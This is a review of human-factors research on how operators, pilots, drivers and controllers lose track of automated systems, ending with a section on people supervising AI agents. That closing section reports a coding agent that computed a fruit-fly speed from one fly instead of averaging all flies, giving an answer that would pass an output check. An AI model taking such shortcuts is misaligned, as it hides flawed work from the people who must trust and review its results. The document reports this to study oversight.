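A driver who looks up can see most of what matters within a few seconds, but an operator taking over a chemical plant can't see inside the pipes and tanks. The operator may need to know which way a temperature has been moving, what the automation has done about it and whether that has started to work. If an automatic valve opened two minutes ago and its effect takes five minutes to appear, the operator can learn little from the current temperature about whether the valve has solved the problem.

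Even a single trend can take minutes to establish if the operator needs the roughly eight observations Taylor calculated. Suppose the fastest swings of a gauge take 100 seconds. By Senders's rule, an operator should look at it every 50 seconds, and looking more often would add little new information. Eight looks then take seven intervals of 50 seconds, or almost six minutes. Lu and colleagues' viewers had the same problem on a smaller scale. They took longest to judge speeds, which they had to work out from changes over time.

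An operator can judge the trend much sooner if a chart shows the last ten minutes. Many operators will also remember something from before the failure. An operator can therefore need less than six minutes, but that figure still makes Bainbridge's estimate of 15 to 30 minutes for well-informed decisions more plausible for a plant with many slow, connected variables. A slow plant may also give the operator more time to act, though a slow process can still fail quickly.

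### Finding one's place again

Taking over is partly a problem of returning to an interrupted task. In Rubinstein and colleagues' theory, a person can switch to the new goal before seeing any of the new task, so some warning should help. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that drivers took over about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. The drivers may also have used the warning to put something down or look at the road.

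An operator who was in the middle of a procedure has to remember which step comes next. If the odds of remembering it are 4 to 1 after 15 seconds, they fall to 2 to 1 after a minute and 1 to 1 after four minutes by Schoppek's retrieval formula, unless the operator goes over the step again. The starting odds are invented, and the formula leaves out cues such as a half-completed checklist, which could show the operator where to resume.

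Glanzer's readers returned to the same text after an interruption, but an automated plant keeps running, so its operator has to find out what has changed as well as recover their place. An operator who only remembers exactly where they were before a phone call may resume with a step that the automation has since carried out or that is now wrong.

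## Do the laboratory results hold for professionals in realistic simulators?

The results hold in part. When air traffic controllers in simulators only watched heavy traffic, they knew less about it and were worse at detecting conflicts. But licensed nuclear operators handled a stuck valve about as well when a computer did more of their procedure as when they did it themselves. Researchers still disagree about whether that experiment tested the right kind of failure. Airline pilots mostly keep their hand-flying skills despite heavy autopilot use, but they have more trouble with the mental work of flying without automation.

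### Why professionals might differ

Students in laboratory experiments have usually had only a few hours to learn the task, while licensed operators have spent years learning how a plant behaves and which readings belong together. Operators also work in crews, so one person may notice what another has missed. Alarms signal many faults, and written procedures set out the next step, so operators have less to remember.

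Automation failures in laboratory experiments also differ from those at work. Shayne Loft, a psychologist who runs such experiments, points out that they usually contain a fixed number of failures at random moments, so participants can learn how often the automation fails but not when to expect it. In aviation and defense, Loft has seen automation whose reliability depends on the circumstances, so experienced people can often predict when they will have to step in. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed experiments on automated driving and found only two that used failures in how the parts of a system work together, such as a faulty sensor misleading automation that otherwise works.

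A realistic simulator removes only some of these differences. Operators in an experiment expect something to go wrong, but they have little reason to expect it when monitoring a reliable plant on an ordinary night. Simulator studies may therefore overstate how alert professionals are at work.

Until recently, there was very little evidence either way. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning identified the four studies in Onnasch and colleagues' meta-analysis whose participants were not students. Three measured situation awareness, and none of those found that it fell as automation increased. Only one, Metzger and Parasuraman's 2005 study, measured how well people did the main task after the automation failed. They gave air traffic controllers a computer aid that predicted conflicts, and the meta-analysis counted the study as showing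 no effect.

Endsley reads that study differently. In normal conditions, the 20 controllers did better with the aid than without it. When the aid was unreliable, they tended to do better by hand, though the difference was not significant. The unreliable condition always came last, when the controllers were most practiced, so the experiment may have understated the harm.

### The stuck valve

The main test with professionals comes from the Halden Reactor Project, an international nuclear research program based in Norway. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, analyzed an experiment with eight crews of three licensed operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole plant and its control room. The crews followed a procedure by hand and with three degrees of automation, using a computerized procedure system.

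Each scenario began with a test of the pressure relief valves that took about 30 minutes. The crew opened and closed 16 small pilot valves and checked that the relief valves closed again. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open. The crew was supposed to stop the flow by shutting a separate block valve.

A second problem then arose, such as a leak or a pump failure, and the relief system had to operate. With a relief valve stuck open, the plant would cool too fast and lose coolant unless the crew shut the block valve quickly. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, which set off the relief system again. Each crew went through four versions of this scenario, one for each degree of automation, with a different stuck valve and second problem each time.

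| Measure | Change with more automation |
|---|---|
| Time to respond | No significant change |
| Task performance | No significant change |
| Workload | No significant change |
| Situation awareness | Better |
| Operators' ratings of how well they and the automation cooperated | Worse |
| Operators' ratings of their out-of-the-loop difficulties | Worse |

Jamieson and Skraaning found none of the effects on workload, situation awareness or failure handling that the routine-failure trade-off predicts, and situation awareness changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the trade-off to complex workplaces.

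### Five objections

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues objected to this conclusion on five grounds in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and continued to defend the experiment in later exchanges.

One objection is that operators could score well on the measure of situation awareness by drawing on general knowledge of the plant. After each scenario, they rated how important eight process parameters, such as pressures or temperatures, had been, from 1 to 6. The experimenters reduced each rating to "important" or "unimportant" and compared it with the judgment of plant experts. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.

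Endsley adds that the operators answered after the scenario ended, by which time they might have worked out what had happened. They could have scored well even if they were confused at the critical moment.

Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the stuck valve kept causing trouble throughout the scenario, so operators had to follow it as they worked. They say they chose a questionnaire because scoring eye movements took too much work and freezing the simulation might have disturbed the task. Halden researchers had previously judged awareness from where operators looked, and the results had agreed moderately well with a test that froze the simulation.

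The reply justifies using a questionnaire better than it justifies the claim that awareness improved. The same operators worked in every condition, so general knowledge alone wouldn't explain why scores rose with more automation. But the operators could have learned which parameters mattered from the relevant steps displayed by the computer, without knowing the current values any better.

Eight crews may also have been too few to reveal a difference in performance. Suppose the delay caused by automation varies between crews with a standard deviation of 30 seconds. With eight crews, a simple comparison of two conditions would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect only if the average delay was at least about 35 seconds. A delay of 15 seconds could matter in a plant, but the experiment would probably not detect it.

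Jamieson and Skraaning responded by adding data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. They still found no significant effect on response time or performance, and reported that the new analysis had a power of 94%. Power is the chance of detecting an effect of a particular size, so the result makes a large effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

The operators' ratings are harder to interpret. As automation increased, operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties and poorer cooperation with the computer. Wickens and colleagues think these ratings deserve more weight because they directly addressed the research question. Loft agrees, since experts may sense that a system would leave them overloaded in a worse emergency, even if they coped with the simulated one.

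Jamieson and Skraaning say the ratings could also reflect dislike of unfamiliar automation or what operators thought the experimenters wanted to hear. If the crews had made up for real difficulties by working harder, their workload should have risen, but it did not rise significantly. The ratings are a reason to test worse emergencies, but they don't show that these crews performed badly.

Wickens and colleagues also object that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test whether automation helps when everything is working. They are right, but the missing measure has little bearing on whether automation makes failures worse, which is the part of the trade-off that matters for the out-of-the-loop problem.

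A smaller experiment at a French simulator did measure both. Jamieson and Skraaning report in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* that automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no significant effect on participants' handling of failures, situation awareness or workload. Most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they were free to ignore the procedure system. The reported statistics also suggest there were only six participants, so this result adds little.

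Endsley also objected that a crew that had already met one stuck valve would hardly be surprised by the next. Jamieson and Skraaning randomized the order of the conditions, and they say some crews never found the solution. But expecting a fault makes it easier to notice, even if it doesn't tell a crew how to fix it, and noticing failures late is half of the out-of-the-loop problem.

### What counts as an automation failure?

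The remaining objection is that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. Wickens and colleagues say a proper test requires the procedure system itself to fail, for example by disappearing or suggesting a wrong step. In this experiment, a valve failed while the procedure system worked as intended. A system that helps people manage faults might well improve their response to a fault in the plant.

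Even Jamieson and Skraaning have classified the experiment in two ways. In 2018, they listed its main performance result under routine performance, but in 2020 they treated it as a test of failure.

They later argued, in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), that researchers define automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly. They proposed three main kinds:

- Elementary failures, in which an automatic function breaks down, for example because of a programming error or a loss of power.
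- Systemic failures, in which the trouble lies in how the automation and the rest of the system work together. A sensor may give the automation false information, or the automation may hide a broken part by compensating for it.
- Breakdowns in the interaction between people and automation, such as when the automation enters a mode that the operator doesn't know about.

A definition of automation failure that counts only broken autopilots is too narrow. The autopilot on Flight 006 worked as designed, so this definition would exclude the accident, even though it is a clear case of the out-of-the-loop problem.

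The stuck valve also interrupted the automation, because the computer could not continue to the next step of the procedure unless the valve had closed. The crew had to work out what to do without the computer, much as they would have if the procedure system had broken down. Endsley, who accepts most of the other objections, agrees with Jamieson and Skraaning on this one. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, goes further and proposes treating failures as events in a whole system of people and machines.

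The objection still has some force, because a crew can see that a computerized procedure has stopped but may follow a computer's wrong advice without realizing it is wrong. The experiment is therefore better evidence about takeovers when the need to take over is obvious than about failures that a monitor has to detect unaided.

The two sides also disagree about how much one negative result should count. Endsley says the trade-off describes what becomes more likely with more automation, so a few studies that don't find it cannot refute it. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that supporters of the trade-off present it as a universal prediction, and that a theory engineers use to design power plants should work in simulated power plants. Both points are reasonable, but if the effect depends on the task, the crew and the display, designers need to know how, and they can't learn that from the trade-off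 alone.

### A search for out-of-the-loop events

In 2009, researchers at Halden ran a simulation with much more automation. The automation took a reactor from a cold start to half power and did some basic monitoring, while the operators helped when something failed. None of the operators were used to automation that controlled a whole plant, which should have made it easier to lose track.

Jamieson and Skraaning searched the results for out-of-the-loop events in stages. They first looked for unusually poor situation awareness or task performance. They also had a record from a plant expert, who had watched the crews and pressed a button to mark when each crew fell out of the loop and when it recovered. Video, simulator logs and interviews provided more detail.

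Experts then reviewed the possible events and apparently judged that the crew had been in the loop in 127 and probably out of it in 17, about 12%. After analyzing those 17 more closely, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent.

This counts against the idea that professionals who supervise a highly automated plant are constantly lost. But the method was better suited to finding dramatic lapses than small delays. If automation had slowed every crew by ten seconds, no crew would have stood out. The search also included no comparison with crews running the same plant by hand, so it could not show whether automation made lapses more common.

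Jamieson and Skraaning also found that it can be hard to say how automated a realistic task is. For a 1998 simulator study, two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six scenarios by their degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check the classifications by counting how many automatic devices were active, for how long, and how often operators did the work instead. They could justify almost any classification, depending on which formula they used. The trade-off is hard to apply if people can't agree which of two situations is more automated.

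The procedure experiment avoided this problem by changing the automation while keeping the task much the same, as laboratory experiments do. A designer choosing between two whole control rooms can't always change the automation without also changing the task.

### Students in simulated plants

Some experiments that look like evidence about nuclear operators were done on students. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance*, tested 20 students of nuclear engineering and related subjects, none of whom had ever operated a plant, on a simulated control room. After three hours of training and at least three practice runs, each student worked alone on an accident in which a steam generator tube had burst.

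They used procedures on paper, procedures copied onto a screen, and computer-based procedures that also displayed the readings each step required. The experimenters froze the simulation once in each run to ask questions. With the computer-based procedures, the students performed better and reported less workload than with paper, but their situation awareness was worse:

| Kind of awareness | Difference from paper procedures |
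|---|---|
| Perceiving the facts | 19 percentage points lower |
| Understanding what they meant | No significant difference |
| Predicting what would happen | 18 percentage points lower |

This result is nearly the reverse of Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment, where people perceived the facts but understood them less well. Qing and colleagues think the students mostly watched the procedure screen and neglected the other three. If so, the problem was where they looked rather than how deeply they processed what they saw. The students may also have understood the plant equally well in every condition because they had learned how it worked before the experiment.

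The computer-based procedures never failed, so the experiment shows nothing about takeovers. As in the submarine experiments, awareness fell while performance improved.

Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, did make the automation fail. They used a mock chemical plant whose operation resembled plans for small nuclear reactors but was simple enough for psychology students to run. Full automation gave better results than manual control in normal conditions, but worse awareness and performance after a fault. They also let people choose which tasks to give the computer. This helped in normal conditions, but it did not improve awareness or fault handling compared with a system that suggested actions and let the person choose.

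The routine-failure trade-off can therefore appear in a task about running a plant. Its absence at Halden must have some other explanation, such as the crews' experience, their teamwork, the kind of fault or the small sample. The experiments differed in all of these ways, so comparing them can't show which was responsible.

More recent work for the US nuclear regulator suggests that the effects vary even between adjacent levels of automation. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) compared automation that waited for the operator's consent with automation that acted unless the operator objected. People responded faster on some tasks when the automation acted unless they objected, but their workload increased in some scenarios, particularly when the tasks were simple. Deciding whether to stop a machine before it acts can create time pressure.

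Students may still be useful stand-ins for experts when the aim is to find out which tasks are demanding. *Novices as models of expert operators* reports that students doing simplified versions of control room tasks faced mental demands comparable to those of experts doing the full versions. This doesn't show that students would notice or understand the same failures, because a student can be just as busy as an expert while knowing much less about the plant.

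### Controllers who only watch

The crews in the stuck-valve experiment had plenty to do at every degree of automation. Two studies of air traffic controllers came closer to testing pure monitoring. In the 1990s, aviation planners were considering "free flight," in which pilots would choose their own routes and keep their distance from other aircraft. Controllers would mostly watch, and step in if something went wrong.

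In 1999, Willems and Truitt asked experienced air traffic controllers to either direct simulated traffic or only monitor it. When traffic was heavy, those who only monitored took longer to answer questions about it and recalled less of the information shown beside each aircraft. In a similar comparison in 2001, Metzger and Parasuraman found that controllers were worse at detecting conflicts in heavy traffic when they were only monitoring.

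Monitoring did its harm in heavy traffic, contrary to Rouse's account, which holds that control helps only people with attention to spare. If that were right, monitoring should have had its greatest advantage in heavy traffic, when giving instructions takes the most time. The number of aircraft does not explain the difference either, because controllers directing traffic had just as many to follow.

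Passive processing is a more likely explanation. A monitor can follow a few aircraft without making any decisions about them. With many aircraft, the monitor has to rely more on memory and has done less to organize the information in it. The monitors may also have paid less attention because they were no longer directing the traffic.

Gronlund and colleagues studied controllers who were responsible for all the traffic, and found that they did not remember an aircraft significantly better when they had given it more instructions. Being responsible for the decisions may therefore matter more than carrying them out.

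These studies show that expertise does not protect people completely, but the Halden experiment, despite its weaknesses, shows that not every increase in automation clearly harms professionals. The findings are compatible because a crew can hand over many steps of a procedure and still be responsible for the plant, whereas the controllers had handed over the main decisions. How much harm to expect in a particular control room remains unknown.

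### What pilots think about and what they forget

In 2014, Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler tested whether automation frees professionals to plan ahead or lets their minds wander. Eighteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with a lower or higher level of automation, and the experimenters interrupted them to ask what they were thinking about.

| Thoughts | Lower automation | Higher automation |
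|---|---|---|
| The task at hand | 50% | 27% |
| The flight more generally, such as planning ahead | 29% | 56% |

The pilots used much of the time they gained to think about the flight, which agrees with Johannsen and Rouse's finding that pilots with an autopilot sometimes planned more. By subtraction, about 21% of their thoughts were unrelated to the flight with less automation and 17% with more, so the higher level did not make their minds wander more overall.

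The state of the flight made a greater difference. Unrelated thoughts made up 21% of the total when everything was going to plan, but only 7% when the pilots were having trouble. They reached 25% when pilots were not interacting with the automation. Pilots' attention therefore seems to return once they know something is wrong, but a fault they haven't noticed won't bring it back.

In another 2014 study, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots for lost skill by grading their performance in a 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying were mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practiced. These skills held up better than Bainbridge's argument about fading manual skills would suggest, at least for pilots who had learned to fly by hand before they relied on automation.

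The pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with the mental tasks that automation usually does for them. These included keeping track of the plane's position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognizing that an instrument had failed. A pilot without a map has to keep updating a mental picture of where the plane is, so a lack of practice could look like a shortage of working memory. But Casner and colleagues did not test the pilots before they began using automation, so some may never have been good at these tasks.

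Pilots whose thoughts strayed from the flight more often while they were using automation also tended to do worse on the mental tasks. Trouble concentrating might explain both. But following what the automation is doing also gives pilots practice at navigating in their heads, which they miss when they think about something else. If that lost practice explains the link, years of small lapses in attention could cause a loss of skill that shows only when the automation is off.

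## What do field studies and accident reports show?

People supervising automation at work seem to miss problems mainly because they are not looking or do not understand what they see. They also forget things, but in the clearest cases they forget to do something, such as start a checklist, rather than what an instrument last showed. An advantage of evidence from real work is that researchers did not plant the failures. But they did not control the conditions either, so the evidence shows what happens more clearly than why.

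### Sixty airline flights

For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), Berman, an airline pilot, observed 60 ordinary flights at three airlines from the spare cockpit seat. On an airliner, one pilot flies while the other monitors, which includes following the instruments, making set announcements and checking the flying pilot's actions. Berman noted every deviation from the airline's written procedures, however small, and counted 899, or about 15 per flight.

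| Kind of lapse | Number | Share that someone corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 391 | 6% |
| Using checklists | 194 | 14% |
| Other procedures | 314 | 35% |

More than half of the monitoring lapses were late or missing announcements. For example, a pilot should announce when the plane is 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude, just before an automatic chime sounds. Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots made this announcement late or not at all about a third of the time, often by speaking only after the chime. In another 113 cases, pilots skipped a required check, such as confirming an altitude the other pilot had entered. In 67 cases, they did not keep track of the plane itself. One crew was so busy planning a route around bad weather that they missed a message about the fuel.

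These lapses were most common during climb and descent, and longer flights did not have more of them overall. Competing tasks are therefore a more likely cause than boredom, although these phases also have more announcements that pilots could miss.

Some of the lapses do look like forgetting. One first officer should have called for a checklist at 18,000 feet and apparently remembered it only at 10,000. Psychologists call remembering to do something later "prospective memory." It differs from remembering a pressure reading because the person has to think of the task at the right moment, often without a reminder. Such forgetting can contribute to a crash. In *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, Dismukes and Berman (2008) report that in five of the 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 attributed mainly to crew error, the crew forgot a task critical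 to the flight and the checklist did not catch it.

Old memories can also interfere with new ones. On 43 occasions, a pilot answered a checklist item without looking at it, or said it was correctly set when it wasn't. Dismukes and Berman suggest that some pilots may have been remembering an earlier flight, perhaps only a few hours before, on which they had set the same switch. This would be the same mistake that Venturino's participants made when they gave a fire engine's previous value. But a pilot might also answer out of habit, or look at a switch and see what they expect to see. Dismukes and Berman call their explanations somewhat speculative, since an observer can see which way a pilot's head turns but not what the pilot perceives or remembers.

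Pilots may have noticed some of the lapses they didn't correct. Captains who were monitoring corrected 28% of the first officer's lapses, while first officers corrected only 12% of the captain's. First officers may have noticed more than they were willing to mention. In earlier simulator studies, the most common reason pilots gave for not challenging an error was that it seemed too minor.

Dismukes and Berman traced the consequences of lapses on 31 of the flights. They saw no consequences from 89% of the lapses, while 9% left the plane in an undesirable state, such as flying at the wrong speed. They think pilots made mistakes on well under 1% of their opportunities for error.

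Only one observer went on each flight, so nobody could check whether another observer would have counted the same lapses. The study also had no comparison with crews flying by hand, so it can't show that automation caused the lapses. None of the 60 crews faced a sudden emergency, so the study provides evidence about routine monitoring but not about takeovers.

### Drivers on real roads

Studies of cars that steer themselves under the driver's supervision can compare the same people with and without automation. In 2021, Alberto Morando and colleagues at MIT analyzed where drivers looked before and after 290 instances of switching off Tesla's Autopilot on the highway. Drivers spent less time looking at the road while Autopilot was on than after they switched it off. With it on, 22% of their glances downward or toward the center of the dashboard lasted more than two seconds.

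None of these were emergencies, so the study shows that drivers looked away more but not that they missed hazards. Drivers also chose when to switch Autopilot off, and may have done so when the road ahead was about to need more attention, which would exaggerate the difference.

Drivers may become less attentive as they get used to a system. In 2021, Ian Reagan and colleagues reported on 20 people who each drove a loaned car for four weeks. Ten of them had a Volvo that could keep itself in its lane. By the end, these drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. Most laboratory experiments are too short to show such a change, but ten drivers are too few to show how common it is.

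The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research group, reported in 2024 on 14 people who drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on. They set off 3,858 warnings to pay attention, or about one every three miles. This overstates how often they were distracted, because the car judged attention by the force on the steering wheel. The driver had at least one hand on the wheel for about half of the warnings.

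These studies measure what drivers do with their hands and eyes, so they can detect inattention but not forgetting. A driver who looks at the road but has forgotten the car in the next lane would count as attentive.

### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012. The plane had been cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet, and the captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes before the trouble began. Two copilots were at the controls.

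| Time since the autopilot switched off | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Ice crystals block the speed sensors, and the autopilot switches off. One copilot takes over and pulls the nose up. |
| 11 s | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds. |
| 46 s | A stall warning begins to sound continuously. |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns. The plane is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. |
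| 4 min 23 s | The recordings end as the plane hits the water. |

A plane stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The copilot who was flying mostly kept pulling the nose up. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it.

Forgetting recent readings explains very little of this. The copilots had been watching a steady cruise, and they noticed at once that the speed readings were lost. The plane climbed to about 38,000 feet before it fell, but they could see this without remembering the original altitude because the altimeter and pitch display kept working. The speed sensors also recovered within about a minute.

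The copilots needed to recall the procedure for unreliable airspeed from long-term memory, in which pilots set a known nose angle and engine power. The BEA concluded that they never connected the missing speeds with this procedure and never understood that the plane had stalled. No one can know whether they had forgotten the procedure or failed to recognize that it applied.

The BEA pointed to a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude and in dealing with unreliable airspeed readings. This is a problem of skill, but the copilots' skills had not necessarily faded, since they may never have practiced this task enough.

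The displays made the problem harder to understand. The crew received no clear message that the computers had found the speed readings inconsistent, and no instrument showed the angle at which the wings met the air. The stall warning was also misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the angle data and the warning stopped, although the plane was still deeply stalled. When the copilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so someone judging by the sound alone could have concluded that lowering the nose was the mistake.

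So the accident is better evidence of poor understanding, inadequate training and confusing displays than of forgetting or inattention. It also shows that a person can notice an automation failure immediately and still take over badly.

### The test car in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had an employee behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) combines the car's data with video of the employee.

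She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she spent 34% of that time looking down toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put her phone. A television show was streaming to her account throughout the trip.

| Seconds before impact | The software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down |
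| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Predicts that the "vehicle" will stay in the next lane | Still looking down as the car leaves a curve |
| 2.6 | Changes the classification to a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision but holds off braking for one second | Still looking down |
| 1.0 | Still holding off braking | Looks up |
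| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off as the operator takes the wheel | Starts to steer left |

The car was traveling at 39 miles per hour when it hit the pedestrian. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The operator had probably not seen the pedestrian before she looked up, so she had not forgotten her. The view was clear when the software first detected the pedestrian, but the car was still in a curve, where drivers seldom look beyond their own lane. By the time the pedestrian stepped into the lane next to the car's, the operator had been looking at the console for about two seconds. When she looked up, her last view of the road was only five seconds old. People can usually remember something for that long, but what she remembered of the road was out of date.

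She began to steer about one second after she looked up. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond in time to prevent the crash. Supervising drivers took an average of 2.14 seconds to respond in the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, so an attentive operator would have had a good chance of avoiding the crash.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. It ruled out fatigue and inexperience, and nothing in the report suggests that she had lost her skill at braking or steering. The evidence also supports poor warnings as a cause. The software tracked an object in the road for more than five seconds but gave no alarm until the last fifth of a second. Its designers had added a one-second delay before braking to avoid reacting to false alarms, and no sound alerted the operator when the delay began.

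The Volvo's factory-fitted warning and braking systems might have prevented the crash, but they switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's path. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and automatic braking would have avoided a collision in 17 of the 20.

Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, argues that people can't know when to step in if a machine fails silently. His example is Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which strayed off course in 1983 and was shot down by a Soviet fighter. The pilots probably did not realize that the autopilot was still holding a fixed heading instead of following the planned route.

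The clearest memory failure in the Tempe crash was in the software. Each time it changed the pedestrian's classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go. It therefore kept treating her as a new object that was standing still or moving along a lane, even though she was steadily crossing the road.

The NTSB calls the operator's long distraction a typical effect of complacency. The video shows that she looked away, but not whether she trusted the car, was bored or wanted to watch the show. The report does not compare this drive with her driving by hand, so it can't show how much the automation changed her behavior.

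Other operators used phones too. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, even though supervisors rarely checked the videos. About five months before the crash, the company also reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. The NTSB listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators among the contributing causes.

### What accident reports leave out

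Readers of the Tempe report know from the first page that a pedestrian is about to cross, which makes the operator's five seconds of looking away seem far more reckless than they may have felt in the car. About 23 minutes earlier, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident.

Dismukes, Berman and Loukopoulos (2006) tried to reduce this hindsight in *The Limits of Expertise*, a review of 19 US airline accidents that investigators had attributed mainly to crew error. For each accident, they asked why any crew that knew only what the accident crew knew might have been vulnerable to error. This is fairer than asking what the crew did wrong, but the answer is still a judgment because nobody can replay the accident with a different crew.

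Accident reports also leave out people who had the same lapse without an accident. In 1994, a US government review found that inadequate monitoring, or a failure to challenge errors, had played a role in 84% of major airline accidents attributed to crew error over 12 years. How strongly this suggests that poor monitoring causes accidents depends on how common poor monitoring is on safe flights.

If it occurs on 80% of safe flights, the odds of finding it are 4 to 1 on a safe flight and 5.25 to 1 in an accident, which is hardly a difference. If it occurs on only 20% of safe flights, the odds on a safe flight are 1 to 4, and the odds in an accident are 21 times as high.

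The 60 flights in Berman's study averaged 6.5 monitoring lapses each, so some kind of lapse is common on safe flights. But he recorded trivial lapses that accident investigators would probably ignore, so his count doesn't show what percentage of safe flights had lapses serious enough for investigators to report.

Successful recoveries are especially important evidence of how well people take over from automation. The BEA examined 13 earlier flights on which crews had lost reliable speed readings, and all of them stayed under control. Flight 447 alone would make such a failure seem far harder to survive than it usually is. However, investigators can only study recoveries that somebody reported or recorded, and a driver who looks up just in time has no reason to report it.

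Accidents also usually have several causes that depend on each other. The Tempe crash might not have happened if the operator had been watching, if the software had allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, or if the Volvo's own automatic braking had been active. Since correcting any one of these problems might have prevented the crash, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of it was due to inattention. Dismukes and Berman think that most airline accidents happen when several problems coincide and add to the crew's workload, so that monitoring lapses when the crew needs it most.

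### Supervising AI agents

People have recently begun to supervise AI agents, programs that use a language model to turn a goal into a plan and carry it out, for example by running code or editing files. This differs from watching a car or a plane because the agent usually leaves a written log. Recall matters less because a supervisor who has forgotten an earlier step can look it up, but the log can grow faster than anyone can read it.

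*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh, gives an example from an earlier study. Researchers asked a team of five agents which two of the cities where US presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. To answer, the agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take a person half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

A supervisor who reads along while an agent works may fall further behind. If the agent writes 1,000 words a minute, someone reading at 240 words a minute will be 7,600 words behind after ten minutes, and would need about 32 more minutes to catch up even if the agent stopped.

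A supervisor who reads only part of the log is more likely to catch a mistake visible in a single message than one that shows only when two messages are compared. If the supervisor picks 9 of the 90 messages at random, the chance of picking a particular message is 10%, but the chance of picking both messages in a particular pair is less than 1%. Real supervisors choose more sensibly than at random, but they still have to remember one message until they reach the one that contradicts it. A log therefore reduces the load on working memory but doesn't remove it.

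Security teams already have a similar problem with alerts. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite a 2023 industry survey in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them. They argue that an overloaded operator may see several moderately serious alerts from different parts of a network without recognizing them as one attack. They propose a design for submarines in which AI would explain suspicious events faster than a sailor could read the explanations. They have not tested the design, and they describe their main claim about operators' workload as a hypothesis.

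### Right answer, wrong method

Passi and Singh also observed a computational biology laboratory where researchers test agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on ordinary scientific tasks. The researchers examine an agent's results and logs afterward rather than watching continuously while it works.

In one task, an agent had to compare fruit flies' speed with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer was within the accepted range and would have passed a check of the output alone. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

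Another mistake can be almost invisible even on a graph. Some programming languages number lists from 0 and others from 1. If an agent moves data between them without correcting for the difference, every label can end up on the wrong frame of a video. The lead researcher checks a graph of the flies' leg movements, because the left and right legs of a walking fly should alternate. This catches some errors, but the legs will still alternate if all the labels are off by one frame.

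The difficulty in these cases was knowing how the analysis should work and looking beyond a plausible answer, rather than remembering what the agent had done. Someone doing the fly calculation by hand would have gone through each fly's data and almost certainly noticed that all but one of the flies were missing. Reviewing the agent's result instead resembles the passive processing in Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment.

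The laboratory's job was to find the agents' mistakes, so its members were probably more suspicious than most people who use agents. The fieldwork describes a few cases in detail and does not measure how often reviewers miss an error. It is good evidence that checking the answer is not enough, but weak evidence about how well people supervise agents in general.

### Experienced developers

Software developers have a stronger reason to take shortcuts because they use agents to save time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues of experienced developers overseeing coding agents. The developers tended to trust that an agent would do what its plan said, and to assume that code was correct if it passed automated tests. They also became distant from the code they had to review, which made even simple problems hard to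 find and fix.

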